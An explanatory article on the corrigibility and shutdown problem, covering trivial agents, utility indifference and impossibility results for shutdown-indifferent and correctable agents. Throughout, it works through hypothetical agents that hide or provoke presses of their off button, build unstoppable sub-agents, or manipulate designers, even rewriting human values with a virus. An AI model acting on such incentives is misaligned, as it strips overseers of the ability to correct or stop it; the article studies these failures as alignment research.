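# When sets of alignment requirements can be met only by useless or trivial agents

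## What does it mean for requirements to have only trivial solutions?

In AI safety research, a specification is a list of conditions that a designer wants an artificial agent to satisfy. Each condition is a desideratum (plural desiderata). Many concern control, such as requiring the agent to stop when its operators tell it to, let them change its goals, and leave its off switch alone. For more than a decade, researchers have written such lists in mathematical form and looked for agents that satisfy them. Sometimes they have found that no agent does. In other cases only useless agents do, such as one that never acts or one that ranks every outcome the same. An agent that meets a specification without doing useful work is a *trivial agent*.

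### A robot that never moves

Take a robot whose job is to carry a vase from a shelf to a table. Things can end in three ways: the vase is on the table, the vase is still on the shelf, or the vase is in pieces. The robot has an off button. Its designer worries about accidents and about losing control of the machine, and writes down five conditions:

1. When someone presses the button, the robot stops.
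2. The robot does nothing to keep people from pressing the button.
3. The robot does not press the button itself or trick anyone into pressing it.
4. The robot does not build or start any machine that ignores the button.
5. The robot does not break the vase.

A robot that never moves meets all five requirements. It cannot block the button, build an accomplice or drop anything, so the vase stays on the shelf. When someone presses the button, the robot is already still. Its owner may well press the button out of frustration, but the robot has taken no step to bring that about.

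The obvious fix is to add a sixth condition, that the robot gets the vase to the table as reliably as it can as long as nobody has pressed the button. This is a *usefulness condition*, which requires the agent to otherwise pursue its task competently. The motionless robot fails this condition, so the designer can no longer use it as an easy proof that some robot meets all the conditions. A robot that works hard to move vases may not meet them all either, because it may have a reason to stop someone from pressing the button.

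### Agents, policies and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation it can meet. For example, "never move" and "carry the vase unless the floor is wet" are both policies. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat a policy as a set of functions, one for each decision, that map what the agent can observe at that point to what it does.

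A *utility function* gives each outcome a number. Suppose the designer scores the vase on the table at 1 and the vase in pieces at 0, and the vase on the shelf belongs somewhere in between. The usual way to find its score is to look for a gamble between the other two outcomes that is exactly as good as leaving the vase on the shelf. If that gamble is a trip to the table with a three-quarters chance of success and a one-quarter chance of breakage, the shelf scores 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

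The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A trip that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in breakage has an expected utility of 0.9, so a robot that maximises expected utility sets off. If the trip succeeds only six times in ten, its expected utility is 0.6, and the robot stays put. Standing still therefore doesn't prove that a robot is trivial, because a trivial robot would stay put whatever the odds. If all three outcomes have the same utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so every policy is optimal, including one that smashes the vase.

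Multiplying every utility score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change an agent's preferences, because only the relative spacing of the scores matters. But when a designer combines two utility functions, one for ordinary work and one for shutdown, rescaling or shifting only one of them can change the agent's preferences, because the scale of one relative to the other determines which situation the agent prefers.

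The standard justification for representing an agent's preferences with a single set of numbers is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern from the 1940s. It rests on four axioms about preferences over gambles, which Abram Demski lists. Completeness means the agent ranks any two gambles as better, worse or exactly equal. Transitivity means if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means replacing a gamble inside a larger one with a worse gamble never improves the larger one. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

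Completeness is the most important axiom here, though many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It matters for off buttons because an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which Thornley (2024) distinguishes in *The shutdown problem*. *Indifference* is an exact tie, so any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. With a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out, the agent ranks neither option above the other, and a small improvement to one need not change that.

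The usual model for agents that act over many steps is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and the action taken, and a reward function that gives the agent rewards as it acts. For the robot, a state would record where the vase is and whether anyone has pressed the button. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Thornley keeps the states, actions and timesteps but leaves out the reward, because he models an agent whose training is over. He also notes that statements about what a machine "wants" can be read as statements about how it acts.

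### Two lists of requirements for an off button

The list that most later work starts from comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An agent is *corrigible*, roughly, if it accepts correction or shutdown by the authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. To study a small piece of that idea, they set up a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having seen which, takes a final action. The programmers have a utility function for the ordinary task, U<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and another, U<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

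1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press its own button or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that meets all five conditions. Their main candidate makes the agent indifferent to the shutdown button, but it fails the condition on sub-agents, among others. A decade later, Nayebi restated the five conditions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) and judged that existing proposals satisfied them only partially.

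Thornley gives a shorter version. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

Both lists end with a usefulness condition, and the other conditions are easy to satisfy without it. In the three-step model, let U be 1 if the agent does nothing at the first step and shuts down at the last, whatever has happened to the button, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes U shuts down after a press. It has no reason to prevent or cause a press, since it will shut down anyway, and no reason to build anything. This U therefore solves the problem that Soares and colleagues left open if the clause about U<sub>N</sub> is deleted. The same agent also satisfies Thornley's list without its last clause.

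The motionless robot is a slightly harder case because Soares and colleagues treat shutdown as something the agent does, so an agent that never acts passes only if idling counts as shutting down. It presumably does for a robot in an empty room, but it may not for one halfway through putting up a building, where, they point out, stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

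A constant utility function does worse than either. It removes every incentive to interfere with the button, but also the incentive to shut down after a press, so it fails the first desideratum. It is a problem for specifications that require only the absence of bad incentives, because it can satisfy them without being useful.

Their informal account of corrigibility, which comes before the five desiderata, doesn't require the agent to be useful. It does require the agent to tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers. This rules out an agent that never acts, but not one that repairs its own off button and does nothing else.

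*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) changes Thornley's list in three ways. It limits the conditions to particular circumstances, such as those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. And it drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent about to do great harm might do well to encourage one. It keeps the requirement that the agent pursue goals competently, which matters more without the ban, because an agent that spends all its time asking people to switch it off would meet every other condition.

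A definition that looks much more demanding can also have a trivial solution. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. An obedient agent shuts down whenever the human asks. A vigilant human asks whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it. An agent is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on balance. They prove that any such agent is beneficial, meaning that it gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. But if shutdown is harmless, an agent that always shuts down meets all three conditions. It is clearly obedient and cautious, and the human is vigilant by default, because the agent stops whether or not the human asks, so letting it continue is never worse than stopping it. The theorem therefore applies to this agent, and its benefit is exactly zero if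 shutdown is worth zero.

Carey and Everitt recognise the general problem. They say that their related notion of shutdown alignment admits "over-cautious" agents that shut down too often, and one of their theorems assumes "no indiscriminate shutdown". Their proposed algorithm reintroduces usefulness by maximising it, with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints.

How much a usefulness condition excludes depends on its wording. Maximising U<sub>N</sub> is a very strict standard, because an agent fails it by giving up even the smallest amount of task performance to keep a sub-agent obedient. "Competently" is a looser standard, and Thornley illustrates the minimum it requires with an agent built to discover facts. Such an agent must generally prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length, and must sometimes accept fewer now to get more later. He explains that usefulness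 belongs in the problem because developers may choose to build useful agents that nobody can reliably shut down if the only agents that can be reliably shut down are useless.

### Kinds of trivial agent

Five kinds turn up repeatedly in this literature, and they slip past different conditions.

- An agent that never acts passes any list made up of prohibitions. It can fail where inaction does damage, or where some condition calls for a positive step.
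- An agent that shuts down at once also passes conditions on obedience. It depends on shutdown being harmless, which it would not be for a system running an electricity network.
- An agent with a constant utility function has no stake in anything, including its own correction. Nothing moves it to resist, or to help.
- An agent that always waits for permission does only what an overseer approves step by step. Its output can never exceed the overseer's attention, and with the overseer away it is the agent that never acts.
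- A collective rule that copies one person turns up where a machine has to serve many people and needs a procedure for merging their preferences into one ranking. A machine that follows such a rule may be extremely busy. The rule is trivial in that it does none of the merging.

### Inconsistent, degenerate or merely in tension

The list of five conditions for the vase robot is a *vacuous specification* because an agent can satisfy it without the behaviour that the designer wrote it to secure, as the motionless robot does. A careful, obedient robot that moves vases all day may well satisfy the list too, so the motionless robot's success is not enough for a negative result. That needs a further argument about all the other agents, and such arguments support conclusions of three different strengths.

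In the strongest case, the requirements are *inconsistent*, meaning that no agent satisfies them all. For example, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently meet both a weak condition of indifference to shutdown and a condition of sanity on bets that leave the probability of shutdown unchanged.

In other cases the set has only *degenerate solutions*, meaning that only trivial agents, utility functions or decision rules satisfy it. In one simple model of correction, an agent that scores only the final outcome, not whether it was corrected, is willing to accept every possible correction only if it gives every outcome the same score.

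Requirements are *in tension* when meeting one more fully tends to mean meeting another less fully. Soares and colleagues use that word for their last two desiderata because they could not say how much time and effort an agent should give up to keep its sub-agents obedient. They reject "as much as it takes" because the agent might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Thorstad calls the performance given up in return for safety a *safety tax*, and no theorem settles whether the safety is worth that loss.

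Whether a set of requirements is inconsistent or has only trivial solutions can depend on which conditions are listed. If only useless agents satisfy a set of safety conditions, adding a usefulness condition makes the set inconsistent. Arrow's theorem on voting is a familiar example. With three or more options to rank, its fairness conditions contradict one another if they include a ban on dictators. Without the ban, the only rules that satisfy them are those that copy one voter. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the second also describes the rules that remain, which gives a designer a better idea of what to relax.

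Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such theorems differently, by the mechanism behind the limit, and class Arrow's theorem as a trade-off. That is reasonable for explaining where the limit comes from, but it does not tell a designer whether any useful solution remains. They also caution that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application.

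That caution applies to the shutdown problem. In 2015, Soares and colleagues found no way to meet their five desiderata, but they did not prove the desiderata inconsistent. They thought it possible that no simple combination of U<sub>N</sub> and U<sub>S</sub> would work. Thornley does prove theorems, but they apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy certain further conditions, including transitivity and, in two of the three theorems, completeness. An agent that violates one of these conditions may avoid the conclusion of any theorem that relies on that condition, and Thornley asks whether anyone could train such an agent and still get useful work out of it.

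## Why does making an agent indifferent to its off button fail?

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to care about its off button, because pressing the button changes how much of the goal the agent will achieve. One way to remove that reason is to adjust the agent's utility function so that it values shutting down exactly as much as continuing to run. The agent would then gain nothing by guarding or pressing the button.

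*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes making an AI indifferent to being shut down when its makers do not fully understand its goals. In its example, a person holds a detonator and is ready to blow up the AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as the success of its plan, taking control would be wasted effort, and the person might still be able to stop it.

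To make an AI indifferent to whether explosives go off, Armstrong picks a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets them off if it comes out one way. For each history up to the measurement, he compares the average utility after an explosion with the average utility without one. He then shifts the utilities of the explosion worlds by the difference, so that the two averages match. This doesn't require understanding the original utility function. But Armstrong warned that an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the arrangement, for example by valuing defection more in worlds where nobody makes the measurement.

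### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

Soares and colleagues examined the idea in the three-step model from the previous section, in which the agent acts, sees whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. In the simplest version, the agent's utility function U equals the ordinary task function U<sub>N</sub> if the programmers don't press the button and the shutdown function U<sub>S</sub> if they do. U<sub>S</sub> assigns a fixed value c to shutting down and a smaller value to anything else.

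The agent will shut down after a press whatever the size of c, since the alternative pays less. The size of c matters for the first action, when the agent can still influence whether a press happens. Suppose that carrying on normally is worth 10 under U<sub>N</sub> if there is no press, and that the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could also hide the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes some effort, so its value without a press is only 9. The expected utilities are:

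- carry on: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c
- hide the button: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c
- provoke a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c

Hiding the button beats carrying on if c is below 7.75. Provoking a press beats carrying on if c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general. Their Theorem 1 shows that if c is low enough, the agent prefers an action that makes a press less likely to normal work, even at some loss of value. The threshold for c is the value of the blocking action minus the loss times p/δ, where p is the chance of no press under normal work and δ is how much the action raises that chance. Here that is 9 − 1 × 0.5/0.4, or 7.75. Theorem 2 shows that if c is high enough, the agent prefers an action that makes a press more likely. They consider this case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to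 press it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows the same dilemma on a grid. An agent heading for a target tile has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables the requests. If the designer bans the agent from refusing requests, it makes a detour to the button. If the designer rewards the agent for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more of them. Thornley proves a similar conclusion from general conditions on preferences, without assuming a particular formula for U.

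In the numerical example, any c between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems, but this range shrinks if the agent loses less utility by manipulating the button. If it loses only 0.1 by hiding the button or provoking a press, the range is 9.775 to 10.025. Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most utility the agent can get without a press, which is 10 here. This works only while that maximum stays at 10. An agent that later wins a lottery can expect more utility from carrying on than from shutting down, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown, while an agent that suffers a setback has a reason to seek a press.

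### A payoff that adjusts itself

The remedy is to make the shutdown payoff depend on what the agent has done. After a press, the agent now gets U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction term f, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

Here E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] is the utility the agent expects from its ordinary task if it takes action a and the button is not pressed. Adding this term compensates the agent for the work that a press would interrupt, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a] removes the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a press.

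Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the last step, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the expectations in f depend on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on U, which contains f. After a press, the agent chooses exactly as if it were maximising U<sub>S</sub> alone, and shuts down (Theorem 3).

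Theorem 4 follows by adding up the terms. After a press, the agent expects

E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a] + E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a] = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a],

which is also what it expects without a press. Since the two cases are worth the same, the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. In the example, carrying on is worth 10 and each trick is worth 9, whatever the odds, so the agent carries on. It will not pay any cost, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

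Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Until the agent learns about the button, it acts exactly like a maximiser of U<sub>N</sub> that is certain nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it continues to maximise U<sub>N</sub>. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) likewise describes an indifferent agent as a pure maximiser of one utility function before a switch and of another after it.

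The method can be useful. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink and later serves anyone wearing one. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its expected total reward is then 0.99, compared with about 0.50 if it judges ages as well as it can. Adding a correction term to its reward between the two jobs cancels the gain from extra customers, so the robot goes back to judging ages. *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a 2017 forum post, puts such corrections into a single form, in which the agent receives the difference between what it expected under its old reward and policy and what it expects under the new ones. The post also applies this to interruptions during learning.

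Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent has no reason to keep the correction term in its reward, because it would expect neither to gain nor to lose anything by deleting it. They suggest altering the formula slightly to make the term more stable.

### Nothing for stoppable successors

The corrected utility function fails desideratum 4 completely, because it gives the agent no reason to make its sub-agents and successors obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose this takes a little extra time and lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.99. Suppose also that U<sub>S</sub> is 0 if the machines stop after a press and −1,000 if they keep running.

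With the safe software, f is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, so the agent expects 0 + 9.99 = 9.99 after a press. With the unsafe software, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The correction cancels the entire penalty, so the agent writes the unsafe software to gain 0.01, and would do the same if the penalty were a million. By Theorem 6, if one of any two actions is better under U<sub>N</sub> by any margin, the agent takes it, however much worse it is under U<sub>S</sub>.

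Arbital's overview *Utility indifference* traces the failure to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Actions that would be disastrous after a press raise the bonus by as much as they lower the shutdown score, so the agent has no reason to avoid them. An agent that can modify itself also has no reason to keep its shutdown function. If the designer instead fixes the bonus in advance, the agent will disapprove of future versions of itself that use a different one.

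Small savings of this kind are easy to find. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler form of indifference and mentions an AI that could reuse its shutdown button's materials or computing power for something slightly more valuable. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can produce an agent that follows shutdown instructions and benefits the user, but they have to exclude the heavy machinery problem by assuming that the human can still shut everything down, including sub-agents, whatever the agent did first.

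The formula is hard to repair because the failure follows from one of the designer's own requirements. A maximiser of U<sub>N</sub> would write the unsafe software to avoid losing 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed must write it too. If "otherwise maximise U<sub>N</sub>" means behaving this way, no agent can satisfy both this requirement and the one on sub-agents whenever making machinery stoppable reduces U<sub>N</sub> at all. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies the fourth desideratum as the one that the 2015 designs provably fail.

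### Shutting down after bad news

The corrected agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it is about to see a coin toss, and U<sub>N</sub> gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent values each option by the utility it expects if the button isn't pressed. If it watches, heads and tails are equally likely when nobody presses the button, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The arm doesn't affect how the coin lands, but when it lands tails and the arm presses the button, the correction term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, which is now 10.

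This is consistent with Theorem 4, which shows only that the agent won't give anything up to change the *chance* of a press. The agent can still gain by tying the press to something else, because that changes which outcomes are possible without a press.

An agent that reasons like this could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for its own shutdown if the ticket loses, as though this guaranteed the jackpot. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that the programmers would press it. This incentive violates the ban on causing a press. The agent can also have an incentive that violates the ban on preventing one. If the programmers tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change that tendency, if necessary by changing the programmers. Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to what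 the philosopher David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy of managing the news". They thought causal reasoning might fix it, but that the problem with successors would be harder.

Armstrong's own version, in the short forum note *Indifference utility functions*, differs from theirs and removes the advantage of the arm. The signal from the button has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent's compensation after a press is based on what it would have expected if someone had pressed the button and the signal had failed. Half the time, the coin lands heads and the agent gets 10. The other half, the arm presses the button and the agent gets what tails would have been worth with a failed signal, which is 0. The arm is therefore worth 5 on average, the same as watching.

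But the agent now acts as though the button's signal never gets through, when it almost always does. It would bet everything it has on the signal failing, and if someone accepted the bet, it would have a reason to press the button so that the bet could pay off. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version can lead to bad gambles for this reason. The agent also still gains nothing by building successors that can be stopped, because the shutdown utility cancels out of this formula too.

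Arbital describes another approach, which does not try to balance the two payoffs. The agent gives fixed weights to the two cases, such as 75% to its task without a press and 25% to shutting down properly after one, whatever their real odds. Because the shutdown utility no longer cancels out, the agent has some reason to build machinery that can be stopped. This approach goes wrong when an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent commits to pressing its button if and only if the asteroid hits, so the worlds without a press, which carry 75% of the weight, contain no impact.

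Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weight on a button press to match the press's true probability given the agent's choice. In its simplest form, this rule may leave the agent with no acceptable choice. If the weight is 10%, the agent does best to press the button only if the asteroid hits, which makes the true probability 99%. If the weight is 99%, it does best to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the true probability 1%, and so on. Their full proposal uses causal rather than ordinary conditional probabilities.

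Researchers still disagree about whether the problem is open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2015 result as showing that stable indifference to correction remains an unsolved design problem. Hudson reports a way to rewrite an agent's goals that meets every requirement except the one on sub-agents, and offers an extension for that one.

### The war between Northland and Southland

Together, Theorems 3 and 5 determine what the corrected agent does in every situation. Any other utility function that produced the same behaviour would therefore fail in the same ways. A more general result has to start from the agent's preferences, and *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which Audere posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, does this. It uses two conditions, where U is the utility function the agent is supposed to pursue and P is the event it is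 supposed to be indifferent to, such as a press of the off button.

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make P equally likely and A has higher expected utility than B, the agent prefers A.
- **Weak indifference.** If A has higher expected utility than B when P happens, and also when P doesn't happen, the agent prefers A.

The first condition is one way to formalize the requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its task. The second is one way to formalize the ban on preventing or causing a press, because an agent that violates it gives up utility whether or not the button is pressed, just to change the probability of a press.

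Now suppose that Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one of them will win. The agent wants to profit by betting on the winner, and its designer wants it to be indifferent to which country wins. It has to send its bet by courier to someone in one of the two countries. The courier is also a gifted campaigner for peace, who will try to talk the local king into surrendering, so whichever country he visits will probably lose. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. The agent has four options:

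| Action | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: courier to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: courier to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: courier to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: courier to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

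The two conditions rank them as follows:

1. NN and NS make a Northland victory equally likely, and NS has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS beats NS by 0.1 whichever country wins. By weak indifference, it prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN make a Northland victory equally likely, and SN has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, it prefers SN to SS.
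4. NN beats SN by 0.1 whichever country wins. By weak indifference, it prefers NN to SN.

The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. These preferences are circular, so no agent with transitive preferences can satisfy both conditions here.

The second and fourth steps look odd because the preferred action has a much lower expected utility, 0.1 instead of 0.8. SS is better than NS whichever country wins, but it makes the less profitable outcome far more likely. Thorstad illustrates the same mistake with a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Weak indifference requires an agent with an off button to reason the same way, since its designer wants it to ignore its influence on the odds of the button being pressed.

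An ordinary maximiser of U avoids the circle by violating weak indifference. It chooses NS or SN and accepts the courier's effect on the war as part of the plan. The 2015 agent violates the other condition. If a Northland victory is treated as the case without a press, the agent considers only the column for that victory and chooses NN, which has a true expected utility of 0.1, although NS offers 0.8 with the same odds.

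One reader recast the story in terms of an AI developer. NN becomes a plan that looks dangerous enough to provoke a shutdown, combined with a large investment in factories that will pay off only if no shutdown comes. Audere describes a simpler case in which the 2015 agent can bet on its own shutdown. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it cannot affect whether the button is pressed. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is, even if a press is very likely.

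### Why every non-constant utility function is exposed

The conflict requires only two outcomes that U scores differently. We can call them good and bad, with utilities 1 and 0. Adding 0.1 to every utility in the table and dividing by 1.1 puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing any comparison. Each entry can then be replaced by a gamble between the two outcomes: 1.0 becomes the good outcome for certain, 0.9 a 10/11 chance of it, 0.0 a 1/11 chance, and −0.1 the bad outcome for certain. Combining these gambles with two ways of influencing the button produces the same circle for any goal.

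This construction assumes that both outcomes remain possible whether or not the button is pressed. That holds for goals about the outside world, such as the number of paperclips a year from now, but it could fail for a goal whose outcome shutdown fully determines. An agent with a constant utility function prefers no outcome to any other. No action ever has a higher expected utility than another, so neither condition ever applies, and the agent meets both trivially.

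Replacing weak indifference with a more natural condition doesn't help. Suppose the designer asks only that the agent be indifferent between two actions that have the same expected utility if there is a press and the same expected utility if there isn't. Let A be any action that has higher expected utility than B in both cases, and let C be an action that has the same expected utility as A in each case but makes a press exactly as likely as B does. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets, and it is indifferent between A and C by the new condition. So it prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

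The claim is that no general method for building agents can guarantee both conditions in every situation. The proof still allows an agent to meet both in many individual situations. For example, an agent with only one available action meets them trivially.

### Are the two conditions worth wanting?

Several readers of the post questioned the conditions. One suggested an agent that cares only about what happens while its switch is on, and argued that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't plan for good outcomes after someone presses it. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. Another reader rejected indifference and argued that a corrigible agent should *want* to shut down when its users want it to.

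A more serious objection is that sane pure bets can require an agent to prefer a terrible action. Suppose an AI has the task of raising human intelligence using nanomedicine, and scores better the sooner people benefit. It could run careful studies and work with people to scale up what succeeds. Or it could release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also rewrites their values, so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of someone pressing the off button is close to zero either way, and the reader who raised the case supposes that the details can be arranged to make the two chances equal. The virus works faster because the AI doesn't have to address anyone's worries, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer it.

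The example shows that two actions can make a press equally likely for very different reasons. With the careful studies, people don't press the button because they have nothing to object to, whereas with the virus they don't press it because they have lost the ability to object. A designer who wants a corrigible agent therefore has good reason to reject the condition as Audere states it.

The designer could narrow the condition to cover only actions that influence the button in the same way, but this doesn't get rid of the circle. The narrower version no longer favours the virus over the studies, because they keep people away from the button by different routes. But it still applies to the war. In NN and NS, the same courier visits the same king with the same arguments, and only the bet in his bag differs. The same is true of SS and SN. All four steps of the proof still hold, so an agent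 with transitive preferences must sometimes turn down the better of two bets that have no effect on the button, or give up utility in both cases to change the odds of a press.

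## Can an agent accept every correction and still prefer some outcomes to others?

Designers may want to correct an agent by switching it off, or by giving it a new goal halfway through a job, chosen only after they see how the job is going. An agent that cares how things turn out will have a reason to avoid the corrections it likes less.

### Ten steps and three endings

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, works this out in a very small model in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). An agent starts at B, one of three places (A, B and C), and acts for ten steps. Its reward depends only on where it is at the last step. At the first step, its designers try to correct it. If they succeed, it must follow a policy of their choosing from then on, such as "go to A". The agent can stop them by taking an action called *disable*, and then it moves freely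 among the three places until the end.

The agent's only decision that matters is therefore whether to disable correction. If it does, it can finish wherever it likes, and otherwise it finishes where the correction sends it.

The agent is *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies avoids *disable*, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. A weakly corrigible agent may face an exact tie between disabling correction and accepting it, in which case it is as likely to do one as the other.

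### Why only a constant reward will do

Let R(A), R(B) and R(C) be the rewards for finishing at each place, and suppose that they are the same whether or not anyone has corrected the agent. If the correction sends the agent to C, accepting it is worth R(C). Disabling it is worth the largest of the three rewards, because the agent can then go to the best place. So the agent is

- weakly corrigible if R(C) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C)), and
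- strictly corrigible if R(C) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C)).

The second condition is contradictory because the maximum includes R(C), so R(C) would have to be greater than itself. An agent that disables correction can still reach C and collect the same reward, which means accepting correction never gives it more. So no agent of this kind is strictly corrigible to even one correction.

The first condition can hold, but only if no place is better than C. Weak corrigibility to a correction towards A requires that no place be better than A, and the same goes for B. An agent that is weakly corrigible to all three corrections must therefore give all three places the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, including disabling correction and wandering about.

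Strict corrigibility is thus inconsistent in this model, and weak corrigibility to every correction has only a degenerate solution. TurnTrout later said more bluntly that designers can send the agent somewhere only if it already wanted to go there. The correction adds nothing if the agent has a single favourite place, and if it has several, their rewards must balance perfectly.

### Rewarding the agent for being corrected

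The designers could instead give different rewards to corrected and uncorrected endings. Suppose finishing at A, B or C is worth 12, 11 or 10 after a correction, and 2, 1 or 0 otherwise. This agent prefers A to B and B to C. It is also strictly corrigible to all three corrections, because the worst corrected ending, worth 10, is better than the best uncorrected one, worth 2.

A problem arises if the designers don't plan to correct the agent. It can get at most 2 without a correction but at least 10 with one, so it will trick them into correcting it if it can.

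One reader of the post suggested a separate set of rewards for endings in which nobody corrects the agent and the agent hasn't disabled anything. The corrected ending must then be worth exactly as much as the best of these, because the agent would have a reason to provoke a correction if it were worth more, and a reason to talk the designers out of one if it were worth less. Utility indifference tries to achieve this equality. TurnTrout replied that even then, manipulating the designers is as good for the agent as leaving them alone, so it may manipulate them.

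The same reader found a case that no reward based only on the final state can handle. Suppose the designers are going to change their minds on their own and correct the agent at the second step. The agent could instead manipulate them into it at the first step and erase their memory of the manipulation. Both courses lead to the same final state, so the agent has no preference between manipulating the designers and being honest with them.

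### How many reward functions allow one correction?

Designers might settle for an agent that accepts one particular correction, say to A. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and two of the six give A the highest reward. A third of these reward functions therefore make the agent weakly corrigible to A. With *n* places, the share is 1/*n*.

If the corrected ending has its own reward, the agent can reach four endings: A after a correction, or A, B or C without one. The corrected ending gets the highest reward in a quarter of the ways to assign four different rewards to these endings, and agents with those rewards are strictly corrigible. With *n* places, the share is 1/(*n* + 1), which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

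These shares assume that the designers have fixed the correction in advance. If the correction depends on what they see, the agent is more likely to find one it likes, so it has less reason to avoid correction altogether. But it also has a reason to steer the designers towards the correction it prefers.

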